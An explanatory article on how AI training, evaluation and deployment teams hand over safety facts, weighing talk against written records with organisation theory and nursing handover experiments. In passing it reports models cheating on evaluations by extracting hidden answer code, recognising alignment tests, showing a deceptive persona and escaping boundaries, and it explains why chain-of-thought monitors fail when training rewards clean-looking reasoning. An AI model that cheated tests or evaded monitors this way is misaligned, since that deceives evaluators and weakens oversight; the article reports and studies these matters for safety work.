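# Informal communication and written documentation in safety-relevant handoffs between AI development teams

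## What training, evaluation and deployment teams need from one another

Companies that develop large AI models usually divide the work among several teams. A *training team* builds the model, an *evaluation team* tests what it can do and how it behaves, and a *deployment team* releases it, monitors it in use and maintains it. The boundaries differ between companies, and at a small developer one person may belong to all three teams. Where the work is divided, each team depends on facts that the others hold. A *handoff* is the transfer of work, or responsibility for it, from one person or team to another, together with the facts the receiver needs to continue safely.

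A handoff usually involves a *dependency*, meaning that one team's work is right only if another team has done, decided or disclosed something. For example, many current models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people or other software check it for signs of misbehaviour. These checks are of little use if the training team rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless. An evaluator cannot tell this from the reasoning itself and has to learn it from someone who knows how the model was trained.

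Teams pass on such facts in two main ways. *Informal communication* covers talk, meetings, direct messages and chat threads that nobody intends as a lasting record, even where the software stores them. *Written documentation* is a record that someone makes so that a person absent from the conversation can act on it later. *Tacit knowledge* is hard to pass on either way. It is what people can do or judge but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, such as an engineer's sense that a training run looks wrong. Teams are especially likely to lose it through *turnover*, when people leave the organisation or move to other work inside it.

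### One model, from training to operation and back

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes how teams at Microsoft built products on machine learning. It divides the work into nine stages, from deciding what the model is for, through collecting, cleaning and labelling data, to training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Amershi and colleagues point out that evaluation and monitoring can each send the work back to any earlier stage. They also found that models can become "entangled", affecting one another during training even where teams meant to keep them apart. An organisation chart will therefore not show every dependency.

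Training teams today build large language models in broadly the same way, first training them on a very large body of text and then, by reinforcement learning, on tasks. A *reinforcement-learning environment* is a task with an automatic score, which the model receives as a reward. Along the way the team saves *checkpoints*, copies of the model at a given moment. An early checkpoint can behave quite differently from the final one. METR is an outside organisation that tests advanced models. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mentions a "deceptive AI" persona in early checkpoints from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and asks what the company did about it.

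The training team hands a checkpoint to the evaluation team, and in some companies this now happens before other staff may use the model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" implies that the evaluators' result can keep the model out of use even inside the company.

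Developers also hand models to *evaluation partners*, outside organisations such as METR that build or run tests for them. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested what they called "a version of" OpenAI's o1 model before its deployment. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a second version called "railfree" (presumably one without some of the usual restrictions), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the software around the model, and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents its own monitoring had caught during internal use.

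Few outsiders get as much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, chains of thought or even basic documentation of training and deployment. The finding on chains of thought seems too sweeping for at least OpenAI. According to the company's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and another testing organisation, Apollo Research, have used such access since GPT-5. The developer still sets the limits of an outside review. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days and with obtainable data.

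Testing partners also have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR had its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, while the British institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for seven days. A partner with a week is unlikely to find out by experiment what the training team could have told it at the start.

Results then pass to the people who decide on release. They may want a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the public, developers publish a *model card*, which describes a model and its tests, or a *system card*, which also covers safeguards and the release decision. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on how the company reached its decision. But a published card is a poor substitute for a working handoff. OpenAI's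 GPT-5 card describes the training data by broad origin (the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers), which gives an evaluator little help in deciding what to test.

The deployment team receives the approved model with its *safeguards*, the filters, monitors and blocks around it. The model's name may then no longer identify what is running. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards against certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has a different level of protection. The deployment team can learn little about one configuration from a successful attack on the other unless the report states which safeguards were active.

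Finally, training and evaluation teams need information from the teams that operate the system. Some older evidence suggests that they don't reliably get it. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 practitioners and gathered 140 examples of "mismatch", meaning a problem caused by one group's wrong assumption about part of the system that shared information would have prevented. The largest category, at 36%, concerned the trained model, the main thing that data scientists hand to software engineers. Within that category, 14% of the gaps were unstated decisions, assumptions and limitations, and 8% were missing version information. Another 16% of all mismatches concerned the operating environment, and 54% of those were due to missing logs, measurements or user feedback. One data scientist described having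 to investigate a bad prediction without the input data needed to reproduce it.

Lewis and colleagues excluded any problem that shared information could not have solved, so their percentages show where the gaps are but not how much they contribute to failures overall. The interviews also took place in 2019 and 2020, before large language models were in general use. However, a more recent paper describes a similar gap. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that information about real-world use is with the organisations that deploy and use AI tools, and that often nobody collects it.

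### The facts that must cross

Nine kinds of fact directly affect safety at these handoffs. For most of them, it is clear which team has the information, but any team can learn of failures or have doubts that the other teams may need to know about.

| Fact | From whom to whom | What goes wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rewards used in training | Training team to evaluation team and partners | Evaluators may set tasks whose answers the model met in training, and mistake memory for ability. They also do not know which shortcuts the rewards encouraged. |
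| Whether training scored the chain of thought | Training team to evaluators and to those who run the monitors | Monitors trust clean-looking reasoning that training may have taught the model to produce. |
| Which checkpoint the evaluators tested | Training and evaluation teams to those who decide on release | Decision-makers apply the results to a model that has since changed. |
| Which safeguards were switched off | Whoever sets up the test to evaluators, partners and the deployment team | With safeguards on, refusals can pass for inability. With them off, people who supervise the test may rely on a protection that is not there. |
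| How hard evaluators tried to draw out a capability | Evaluation team and partners to those who decide on release | A low score passes for a ceiling when it reflects only a brief or clumsy attempt. |
| Known failures | Any team to the others, including from operation back to training | Nobody watches for the failure in use, and the next model may inherit it. |
| Doubts short of a finding | Whoever has the doubt to someone able to check it | Weak signals stay with separate people, and nobody puts them together. |
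| Reasons for a decision | Those who decided to those who later operate or change the model | Successors cannot tell whether the decision still holds after the model or its use has changed. |
| Who may stop the work | Management to everyone who might see a danger | A person who sees a danger loses time looking for someone with authority, or assumes that another has already acted. |

To interpret a test score, a release team needs to know what the evaluators ran. OpenAI calls the exact system and conditions of a test its *configuration*. Much of the configuration is the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. The strength of *elicitation*, the attempt to draw out a capability, depends on the harness and on the budget of tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). In one British test of hacking skills that OpenAI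 cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A release team that saw only the result at 10 million tokens would underestimate what the model can do.

Evaluation teams also need to report a test's purpose along with its score. OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can do at its best, which need the strongest credible setup, from comparisons between models, which need the same setup for every model. Safeguard tests need an attack as strong as a real adversary could mount. A standardised harness may be sound for ranking two models but still understate what either can do, so a comparison labelled as a capability test could mislead the release team even if every number in it is correct.

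The same is true of the scoring rule. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol measured a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when METR discarded the affected attempts. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. A deployment team that received any one of these figures without its scoring rule would get a false picture of how much is known.

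Doubts are harder to put into a report because they have no pass or fail result. In a test that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to expect that a high score might block its deployment, and looked for deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition. That figure does not overturn the reassuring behavioural result, but it gives the next reader a reason to rely on it less.

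A useful record of a decision includes what would change it. METR found Anthropic's report on sabotage risk mostly clear, but recommended that the company say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Without this, a later team that learns of an error in one test has to reconstruct the whole argument to see whether the error matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives simpler reasons for a decision to hold back. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. A reader can at least ask later whether those protections exist.

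### Recorded, received and true

When a handoff fails, it matters whether someone wrote the information down, whether it reached the person who needed it, and whether it was true. People tend to ask the first question, but the three are separate. Information may be in a log that nobody on the evaluation team can open. A warning given in a corridor may reach the right person and leave no record, and a carefully completed form can spread a mistake to everyone on the distribution list.

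METR's work with developers shows that information can be recorded and passed to an evaluator without being independently verified. Because METR cannot observe training, it draws up a checklist of assumptions and asks the developer to confirm each one. In the Anthropic review, these included whether training had silently reduced a dangerous capability, whether reasoning about deception had received negative rewards, and whether METR could get the same performance from the model as the company's own staff. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances beside the assumptions they supported. It said it had not independently verified the assurances and took them as true for the purposes of the assessment.

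In the Anthropic review, one such answer was that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and parts of the risk report changed as a result. The form had been complete and had reached the right reader on time, but it contained a statement that Anthropic later withdrew. METR also sought interviews with employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. This was a sensible check but a limited one, because METR had managed only one interview by the time of writing. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

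For several items on the checklist, the person filling it in must say whether there is any *known* reason for concern. They can answer honestly and still be wrong if the relevant fact never reached them. An external assurance therefore can't be more reliable than the internal handoffs behind it, and a better form would not fix those handoffs.

Even a long document doesn't remove the need to ask questions, because its writer has to guess what readers will want to know. Conversation lets readers ask directly. When METR reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it needed answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside assessors with deep access to a developer's staff and systems, similarly argues that assessors should have a way to request more access as they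 work, because it is difficult to foresee every need.

Chat seems to offer both advantages. METR and Anthropic, for example, discussed the draft sabotage report in a joint channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Slack stores the messages, which gives chat some of the permanence of a document. But the messages appear in the order people sent them, mixed with other business, and they rely on what the participants knew that day. "Fixed, use the later one" may be quite clear to two engineers in the middle of a task but nearly useless to a third who arrives six months later. The newcomer must have access to the channel, suspect that the answer is there, guess which words to search for, and then check whether a later message reversed it. Chat becomes documentation when someone copies the conclusion out of the thread and records it, with its date and scope, where a person who was never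 in the conversation would look.

### Sources of evidence

Direct evidence of how these handoffs work inside AI laboratories is scarce, mainly because the laboratories control it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI's review changed none of them. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Internal messages seldom become public unless something has gone wrong, as when training accidentally scored the chain of thought, or when models broke out of their boundaries and acted against real systems in the incidents that IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses. Incident reports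 are the most direct evidence available, but they leave out the handoffs that worked, and the companies concerned wrote or reviewed many of them. The other evidence is indirect. Organisation theory gives reasons why talk or writing should suit a given task, but does not show that AI teams behave accordingly. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a written handover, but usually in other occupations and on smaller tasks. Interview studies reach the people who do the work, but depend on what they remember and are willing to tell. Turnover data count departures but do not measure the knowledge that people took with them. Accident inquiries in other industries can often draw on internal records and testimony that AI companies rarely publish, but they begin from a known disaster, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

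## What organisation theory says about talking and writing

Organisation theory treats talk and written records as two ways of handling people's dependence on each other's work. Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". The right way to coordinate depends on the kind of dependency.

A handoff is what Malone and Crowston call a producer/consumer relationship, in which one activity produces something that another uses. The consumer often cannot start until the producer has finished, so somebody has to tell the consumer when the product is ready. The product then has to reach the consumer, and when the product is information, this transfer is communication. The product also has to be usable by the person who receives it. An organisation can ensure this by standardising the product, asking users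 what they need, or involving them in its design.

Suppose a training team puts a checkpoint in a shared folder and tells the evaluation team that it is ready. This notifies the evaluators and gives them access to the checkpoint, but the checkpoint may still be unsuitable for some tests, for example because nobody has told them that training rewarded harmless-looking reasoning. Teams can easily overlook usability because the handoff appears complete without it.

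Malone and Crowston also describe two ways for a producer to supply a consumer, which are to deliver goods just when they are needed or to keep a stock. Much the same is true of facts, although Malone and Crowston do not take the comparison this far. An answer given in conversation arrives just when it is needed and requires no storage, but both people have to be available. A written record is a stock of answers that somebody has to produce before anyone asks, and it can go out of date before it is used.

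Malone and Crowston warn that more coordination is not always worthwhile, because it takes time and effort. They hesitate to call their framework a theory because the field was then mostly a collection of analogies and partial results. The framework helps find dependencies that nobody is managing, but it does not predict how well a given method of managing them will work.

### Three kinds of interdependence

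The sociologist James D. Thompson gave a more specific answer in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Kamps and Pólos call the book a classic that most students know only second-hand (*Reducing Uncertainty*, 1999). Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence between the parts of an organisation and matched each to a means of coordination. The examples from model development in the last column are not his.

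| Interdependence | What it means | Means of coordination | Example from model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Units do not pass work to one another, but each contributes to the whole | Standards | Separate teams test for biological and cyber risks. A common report format lets those who decide on release compare the results. |
| Sequential | One unit's output is the next unit's input | Plans | A checkpoint goes from training to evaluation and then to a release decision, on a schedule. |
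| Reciprocal | Each unit's output is an input for the other | Mutual adjustment | Evaluators find that a model recognises their tests, the training team changes the training, and the evaluators have to revise the tests. |

Standards and plans are usually written. In *mutual adjustment*, people change what they are doing as they get new information from one another, mostly by talking. It requires the most communication and the most decisions of the three. In Thompson's account, units with reciprocal interdependence also have the other two kinds of interdependence, so teams that need to talk a great deal still need standards and plans.

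Amershi and colleagues found at Microsoft that evaluation and monitoring can send work back to any earlier stage of model development, although the process looks sequential on an organisation chart. A developer that relies only on a schedule and a release form is therefore managing a reciprocal relationship with tools meant for a sequential one. The form may record that the evaluators tested a checkpoint, but the training team may have changed the model in response to the evaluators' first results.

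The balance can also shift during a project. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* sets out separate mechanisms for coordinating product designers and factories before a project, during design and during manufacturing. The most efficient mechanism is the least costly one that can deal with uncertainty about the fit between product and factory. By analogy, AI teams could agree on naming rules and report formats before training begins, talk frequently while the model is changing, and rely more on fixed procedures once it is in use. The analogy is weaker at the last stage, because users can discover new behaviour in a released model and reopen questions the developer had considered settled.

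### Uncertain and ambiguous matters

Thompson's scheme concerns the flow of work. Later researchers also considered the nature of the information itself. An early study, Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig's *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (1976), found that where tasks were less routine or people depended more on one another, coordination shifted from impersonal rules to personal exchanges and group meetings. This summary of the study comes from Daft and Lengel's *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (1986), which set out what others call media richness theory.

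Daft and Lengel distinguish *uncertainty* from *equivocality*, although both feel like not knowing enough. Uncertainty is a lack of information. People know what to ask, and more data will give them the answer. A situation is equivocal when it has several conflicting interpretations, and people may not even agree on the question. How often a model cheated in a test is uncertain, but a count can settle it. Whether a model that seems to recognise tests is safe to release is more equivocal, and another measurement may not help if the evaluators and the release team disagree about what the first one means.

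For equivocal matters, Daft and Lengel recommend *rich* media, meaning those that can change people's understanding within a given time. They rank face-to-face conversation first, followed by the telephone, letters and memos, impersonal written documents, and finally numeric documents. Conversation ranks highest because people can check at once whether they have understood each other and can also take in tone of voice and body language. However, they say that media low in richness work well for standard data and for messages that people already understand, and that meetings are an inefficient way to distribute large amounts of numerical data.

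*Message Equivocality, Media Selection, and Manager Performance* (Daft, Lengel and Trevino, 1987) reports a field study in which middle and upper managers preferred rich media for ambiguous communications and less rich media for clear ones. High-performing managers were more sensitive to the difference. This gives the theory some support as a description of what managers do, but it does not establish that choosing the right medium made them perform better. The theory's ranking of media fits newer media less well. People did not prefer voice mail to e-mail for ambiguous matters, although the theory predicts they would because voice mail carries tone of voice. Workplace chat is even harder to rank because it is written but allows an immediate reply.

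What Daft and Lengel say about relations between departments is perhaps the part of their theory most useful to AI developers. Departments with different training and goals tend to interpret the same facts differently, which creates equivocality. Departments that depend heavily on one another must exchange a lot of data. Where both conditions hold, they recommend both rich media and a high volume of information, through full-time coordinators, project teams and special studies. AI development appears to meet both conditions. A machine-learning engineer, a biologist and a lawyer may all have to act on one evaluation, and each may interpret it differently. The theory therefore does not support replacing records with talk in a company that meets both conditions.

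*Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* tested how team meetings, routines and staff who link different groups affect performance in hospital care. The study found that routines worked by improving interaction, whereas organisation theory had treated them as a substitute for it. Routines also became more effective as uncertainty rose, although theory would reserve them for predictable work. A release checklist may work in the same way if it prompts an evaluator to call the training team about an unclear entry. Whether checklists do this in AI companies is an open question, and staff who fill one in without speaking to anyone would gain little from this effect.

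Media richness theory describes how quickly people who are communicating now can reach an understanding, but it leaves out those who join later, which is an important gap for the study of handoffs. A meeting can resolve an ambiguous warning for everyone present and leave no record for a successor. Daft and Lengel observe that people reduce equivocality, or conflicting interpretations, before they write rules. This suggests that, on difficult matters, teams should first discuss what a result means and then record the conclusion.

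### The case for talk

The theoretical case for talk begins with the claim that people cannot write down everything they know. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. His earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist turns the handlebars in the direction the bicycle is falling. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the turn varies inversely with the square of the speed. Most cyclists don't know this rule, and memorising it would not teach a beginner to ride.

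For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had not built one was not enough. The study covered only a few laboratories and one device, but it suggests that when an expert leaves a company, a colleague who has only heard about the expert's skill may not be able to pass it on.

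Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, applied a related idea to software in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). In his view, the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the real-world tasks it supports, why it has the structure it has, and how they could change it. He called this understanding a *theory*, which the code and documents express only in part.

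Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One group of programmers had written it, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the full code and documentation and could ask the first group for advice. In several cases they still proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, and made no use of features that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without this guidance, the original design was still visible, but later additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documents alone, and that a program in effect dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up.

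Talking can also take less time than writing. *A coordination theory approach to organizational process design* describes a software organisation in which each engineer owned certain modules of code. The engineers managed dependencies between modules informally, because they knew personally which colleagues used their code. The alternative was to define formally how the modules connected. An engineer who knows that only two people use a module can warn both in a few minutes, while writing a formal specification might take days.

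The *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2001) made this preference a widely adopted rule. It values working software over comprehensive documentation, and describes face-to-face conversation as the most efficient and effective way to convey information within a development team. The 17 software developers who signed it were reacting to projects in which teams wrote long specifications for software that then changed. AI developers have a similar problem, since a detailed account of one checkpoint may be obsolete within days.

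Together, these arguments are a serious objection to relying on documents. Readers without the writer's understanding may not see which parts of a record matter. Keeping records current takes time from people whose skills are scarce, and a neglected record can give false confidence. In model development, the objection applies particularly to elicitation. Two evaluators with the same written instructions may obtain different scores because one has learned, from many attempts, how to help the model past a typical error. A new evaluator would probably learn this faster by working beside that person for a week than by reading a longer manual.

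### The case for writing

The software researchers David Parnas and Paul Clements made the opposing case in "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" (1986). They accepted that no real project goes from requirements to finished software in a logical order, because designers start with incomplete information, make mistakes and change their minds. They still recommended that designers write the documents as if the process had been rational, just as mathematicians publish a clean proof without their false starts. A later reader wants to understand the system and has little use for the history of its design.

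Parnas and Clements wanted designers to record the options they had considered and why they had rejected them, so that people who maintain the system later need not repeat the work. They also treated writing as part of designing, so a decision did not count as made until it was in the documents. A team that follows this rule will notice when a meeting ends without a decision, because somebody has to write the decision down.

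Parnas and Clements thought that most documentation was bad because programmers who regard it as a chore write it late, when they know the system so well that they take its main assumptions for granted. These programmers describe small details and leave out what a newcomer most needs. Parnas and Clements proposed that the designers of a document first list the questions it must answer, then give each fact one definite place, so that a missing fact leaves a visible gap. For example, if an evaluation record has a field for active safeguards, a reader can see that it was left blank, but might not notice the same omission in a general summary of the test.

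Morten Hansen, Nitin Nohria and Thomas Tierney make an economic argument in "What's Your Strategy for Managing Knowledge?" (1999), based mainly on a study of management consultancies. Some of these firms relied on *codification*, which meant separating knowledge from the person who had developed it and storing it in databases for others to reuse. Others relied on *personalisation* and invested in helping staff find and talk to the right expert. Codification is economical when documents are reused, because the firm pays to produce each one once and many people can use it. Personalisation suits unusual problems, where the answers to earlier cases are of limited help.

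Hansen and colleagues advised firms to choose one main strategy and use the other in support, at a ratio of roughly 80 to 20. That ratio is hard to apply to a whole AI developer because some of its problems are new, such as explaining a behaviour nobody has seen before, but evaluators also need to know the checkpoint, safeguards and training rewards for every model. The developer could reasonably codify these recurring facts and rely on experts for the unusual problems.

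### Where the two cases conflict

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Agile Manifesto grants that documentation has value, Parnas and Clements do not believe that real design is orderly, and Hansen and colleagues expect every firm to use both strategies. But the two sides would probably disagree about whether a competent stranger with a good record and no access to the original team could safely change a system. Naur thinks not, however good the record, while Parnas and Clements design their documents to make it possible. They also differ on timing. The Agile Manifesto puts working software first and lets the team write what it needs, while Parnas and Clements regard a design that exists only in people's heads as unfinished.

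Naur's evidence does not settle the first question, because his cases come from his own experience and include no comparison with a team that had the kind of documents Parnas and Clements recommended. The answer may also depend on the kind of knowledge involved. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) distinguishes knowledge that is hard to put into words from knowledge that people could write down but have left unspoken because they keep it secret, take it for granted, or do not realise that a colleague needs it.

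Many of the facts that cross between AI teams are of this second kind. A person can state in a sentence or two whether training scored the chain of thought, which checkpoint the evaluators used, or who may stop a release. The argument from tacit knowledge is no reason to leave such facts unrecorded. It applies much better to judgement, such as recognising that a training run looks wrong or that an evaluation has failed to draw out a capability. To preserve judgement, a company needs people to work together before one of them leaves, because an exit interview or a long handover note would come too late for most of it.

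### How many people would have to talk

Writing becomes more attractive as a company grows, because the number of possible pairs of people grows faster than the headcount. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. When OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of pairs rose about ninefold, from roughly 500,000 to 4.5 million.

These figures greatly overstate real contact, because most pairs never need to speak. Organisations also arrange people so that fewer pairs need to. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's predictions that organisations will group positions to minimise coordination costs, and will put people with reciprocal interdependence together in local groups with some autonomy. When work crosses group boundaries, he predicts that they will rely on task forces if it is reciprocal and committees if it is sequential.

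Suppose a company of 1,000 people divides into 100 teams of ten. Everyone talks to everyone in their own team, and one representative from each team talks to the representatives of all the others. That makes 4,500 pairs within teams and 4,950 between representatives, a total of 9,450, or less than 2% of the possible pairs. If the company grows to 3,000 people in 300 teams, the total still rises about sixfold, to 58,350, because the number of pairs between representatives grows about as fast as the number of possible pairs in the whole company.

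A drawback of the arrangement is that a fact passing through two representatives depends on both of them to recognise its importance and repeat it correctly. Company size also matters, since a person who knows 150 colleagues knows 15% of a company of 1,000 but only 5% of a company of 3,000. The engineers who knew exactly who used their code would find it much harder to keep track of this in the larger company.

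### When a written record pays for itself

A rough break-even rule can bring these considerations together. It is an illustration devised for this reference, not a result from the literature, and the numbers used with it are invented. Writing a fact down pays when

**W + M + eL < r(na + tL)**

All costs are in hours of staff time. The letters stand for the following:

- *W* is the time it takes to write the record, and *M* the time it takes to keep it up to date.
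- *e* is the chance that the record misleads someone.
- *L* is the loss if the fact is missing when somebody needs it. The rule assumes the same loss if the record misleads.
- *r* is the chance that the person who needs the record finds it, reads it and understands it correctly.
- *n*, which stood for the number of staff in the pair count, is now the number of later questions that the record could answer.
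- *a* is the cost of answering one such question by talk.
- *t* is the chance that the person who holds the fact has gone.

The left side is the expected cost of having a record, and the right side is the time the record saves on later conversations and the loss it prevents if nobody is left to ask. The factor *r* reduces both savings because a record only helps if someone finds it.

Suppose a record takes four hours to write (*W* = 4) and two to maintain (*M* = 2), with a 1% chance of misleading someone (*e* = 0.01) and a 50% chance of reaching its reader correctly (*r* = 0.5). Three colleagues will have questions (*n* = 3), and each answer would take half an hour (*a* = 0.5). If the chance that the holder has left is 10% and the loss would be 10 hours, the left side is 4 + 2 + 0.1 = 6.1 and the right side is 0.5 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.25, so the holder should just answer the questions. If the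 chance of departure is 30% and the loss would be 1,000 hours, the left side is 4 + 2 + 10 = 16 and the right side is 0.5 × (1.5 + 300) = 150.75, so writing the record now saves far more time than it takes.

The table adds the two cases in which only one of these conditions changes.

| Chance that the holder has gone (*t*) | Loss if the fact is missing (*L*) | Cost of the record | Saving from the record | Does writing pay? |
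|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 6.1 hours | 1.25 hours | No |
| 0.3 | 10 hours | 6.1 hours | 2.25 hours | No |
| 0.1 | 1,000 hours | 16 hours | 50.75 hours | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1,000 hours | 16 hours | 150.75 hours | Yes |

The rule multiplies turnover by stakes (*tL*), so each matters more when the other is high. Raising the chance of departure from 10% to 30% adds one hour to the saving when the loss is 10 hours, but 100 hours when the loss is 1,000. Higher turnover also lowers the loss at which a record becomes worth writing. With the other numbers unchanged, that loss is about 131 hours if the chance of departure is 10%, and 37.5 hours if it is 30%. For low-stakes facts, the number of questions matters more, as the codification strategy would suggest. In the first row of the table, writing would save time overall only from the 23rd question onwards.

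High stakes favour writing only if the record is reliable enough. The loss *L* appears on both sides of the rule, multiplied by *e* on the left and by *rt* on the right. If *e* is larger than *rt*, higher stakes make the record less worthwhile. In the third row of the table, raising the chance of a misleading record from 1% to 5% would increase the hours lost to the record to 56, which is more than the 50.75 it saves. A developer with much to lose therefore has good reason to have a second person check its important records, even though this takes more time.

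A fact can go missing even when the person who knows it is still there, because nobody else knows to ask. The rule ignores this and counts a fact as missing only when its holder has left. If there were a 20% chance of this whenever the holder was still there, the total chance of a missing fact in the third row would rise from 10% to 28%. A record helps in such cases only if the handoff puts it in front of the reader, since people who do not know to ask are unlikely to search either. The rule also assumes that everything the holder knew is lost when they leave, although colleagues may know part of it. How much knowledge is actually lost would have to be measured.

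The rule also leaves out remedies other than writing and asking. A company can have two people learn the same job, or have software log the checkpoint and the active safeguards automatically, which would reduce *W* to almost nothing. For tacit knowledge, *r* may be close to zero however long the author spends on the record. Records can also leak, and a company may worry that they will be used in court. Hours of staff time are a poor measure of harm to people outside the company. If a developer counts only its own losses, it will set *L* too low for the facts that matter most to safety.

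Finally, the writer spends the four hours, while the benefit goes to colleagues or to a successor the writer may never meet. Some facts also reflect badly on the person who knows them. One of Thompson's propositions, as listed by Nickols, is that people who have a choice are tempted to report successes and suppress evidence of failures. Known failures and doubts are therefore what staff are least likely to write down unprompted, even where the rule shows a large saving for the company, unless managers give them the time and do not punish them for what they record.

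## Experiments on handovers and documentation

The break-even rule depends on probabilities that nobody seems to have measured in an AI company, such as how often a fact is lost when people only talk, or how often a written record misleads its reader. Researchers have measured similar things in hospitals, where staff hand over the same patients several times a day and an observer can compare what one nurse tells the next with the patient's file. Software researchers have also run a few experiments on whether written documents help people who take over a program.

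### Chains of simulated handovers

Two small British experiments measured how much information was lost over a series of handovers. In Pothier and colleagues' *Pilot Study to Show the Loss of Important Data in Nursing Handover* (2005), nurses passed on the details of 12 fictional patients five times in a row. Bhabra and colleagues repeated the design with junior hospital doctors in *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (2007). Both teams counted the facts that remained after handovers using speech alone, speech while the receiver took notes, and speech with a prepared sheet containing the patients' details.

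*Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports the 2005 experiment's results as ranges over the five handovers. Nurses kept 0–26% of the facts with speech alone, 31–58% with notes and 96–100% with the sheet. A fact lost in one handover is unlikely to reappear in a later one, so the lowest figure in each range is presumably the share left after the fifth.

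The average retention per handover follows from that final share. Suppose that each of the five handovers keeps the same proportion *q* of the facts it receives. The share left at the end is then *F* = *q*⁵, which gives

**q = F^(1/5)**

Bhabra and colleagues found that 2.5% of the facts survived five handovers conducted by speech alone. The fifth root of 0.025 is about 0.48, so on average each handover lost slightly more than half of the remaining facts.

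| Experiment | Method | Share left after five handovers | Average kept per handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 2005 | Speech alone | 0% | No meaningful average, because nothing was left |
| Nurses, 2005 | Speech and notes | 31% | 79% |
| Nurses, 2005 | Speech and prepared sheet | 96% | 99% |
| Doctors, 2007 | Speech alone | 2.5% | 48% |
| Doctors, 2007 | Speech and notes | 85.5% | 97% |
| Doctors, 2007 | Speech and prepared sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

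The experiments produced similar results for speech alone and for the sheet, but not for notes. With notes, the nurses retained 79% of the facts per handover and the doctors 97%, and this gap widens over a chain of handovers. At these rates, the nurses would have about 10% of the facts left after ten handovers and the doctors 73%. One possible reason for the difference is that people who take notes decide for themselves what to write down. The experiments were too small to show whether nurses and doctors differ in general.

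An average also doesn't show when the losses occur. If 58% was the share left after the first handover, the nurses who took notes lost 42% of the facts in that handover and only about one in seven of the remaining facts in each later one. If model development follows the same pattern, the first handoff, from the people who did the work to anyone else, is the most important one to record.

The nurses also introduced false facts when they used speech alone, but not when they used either written method. A false fact can do more harm than a missing one, because the receiver has no reason to question it.

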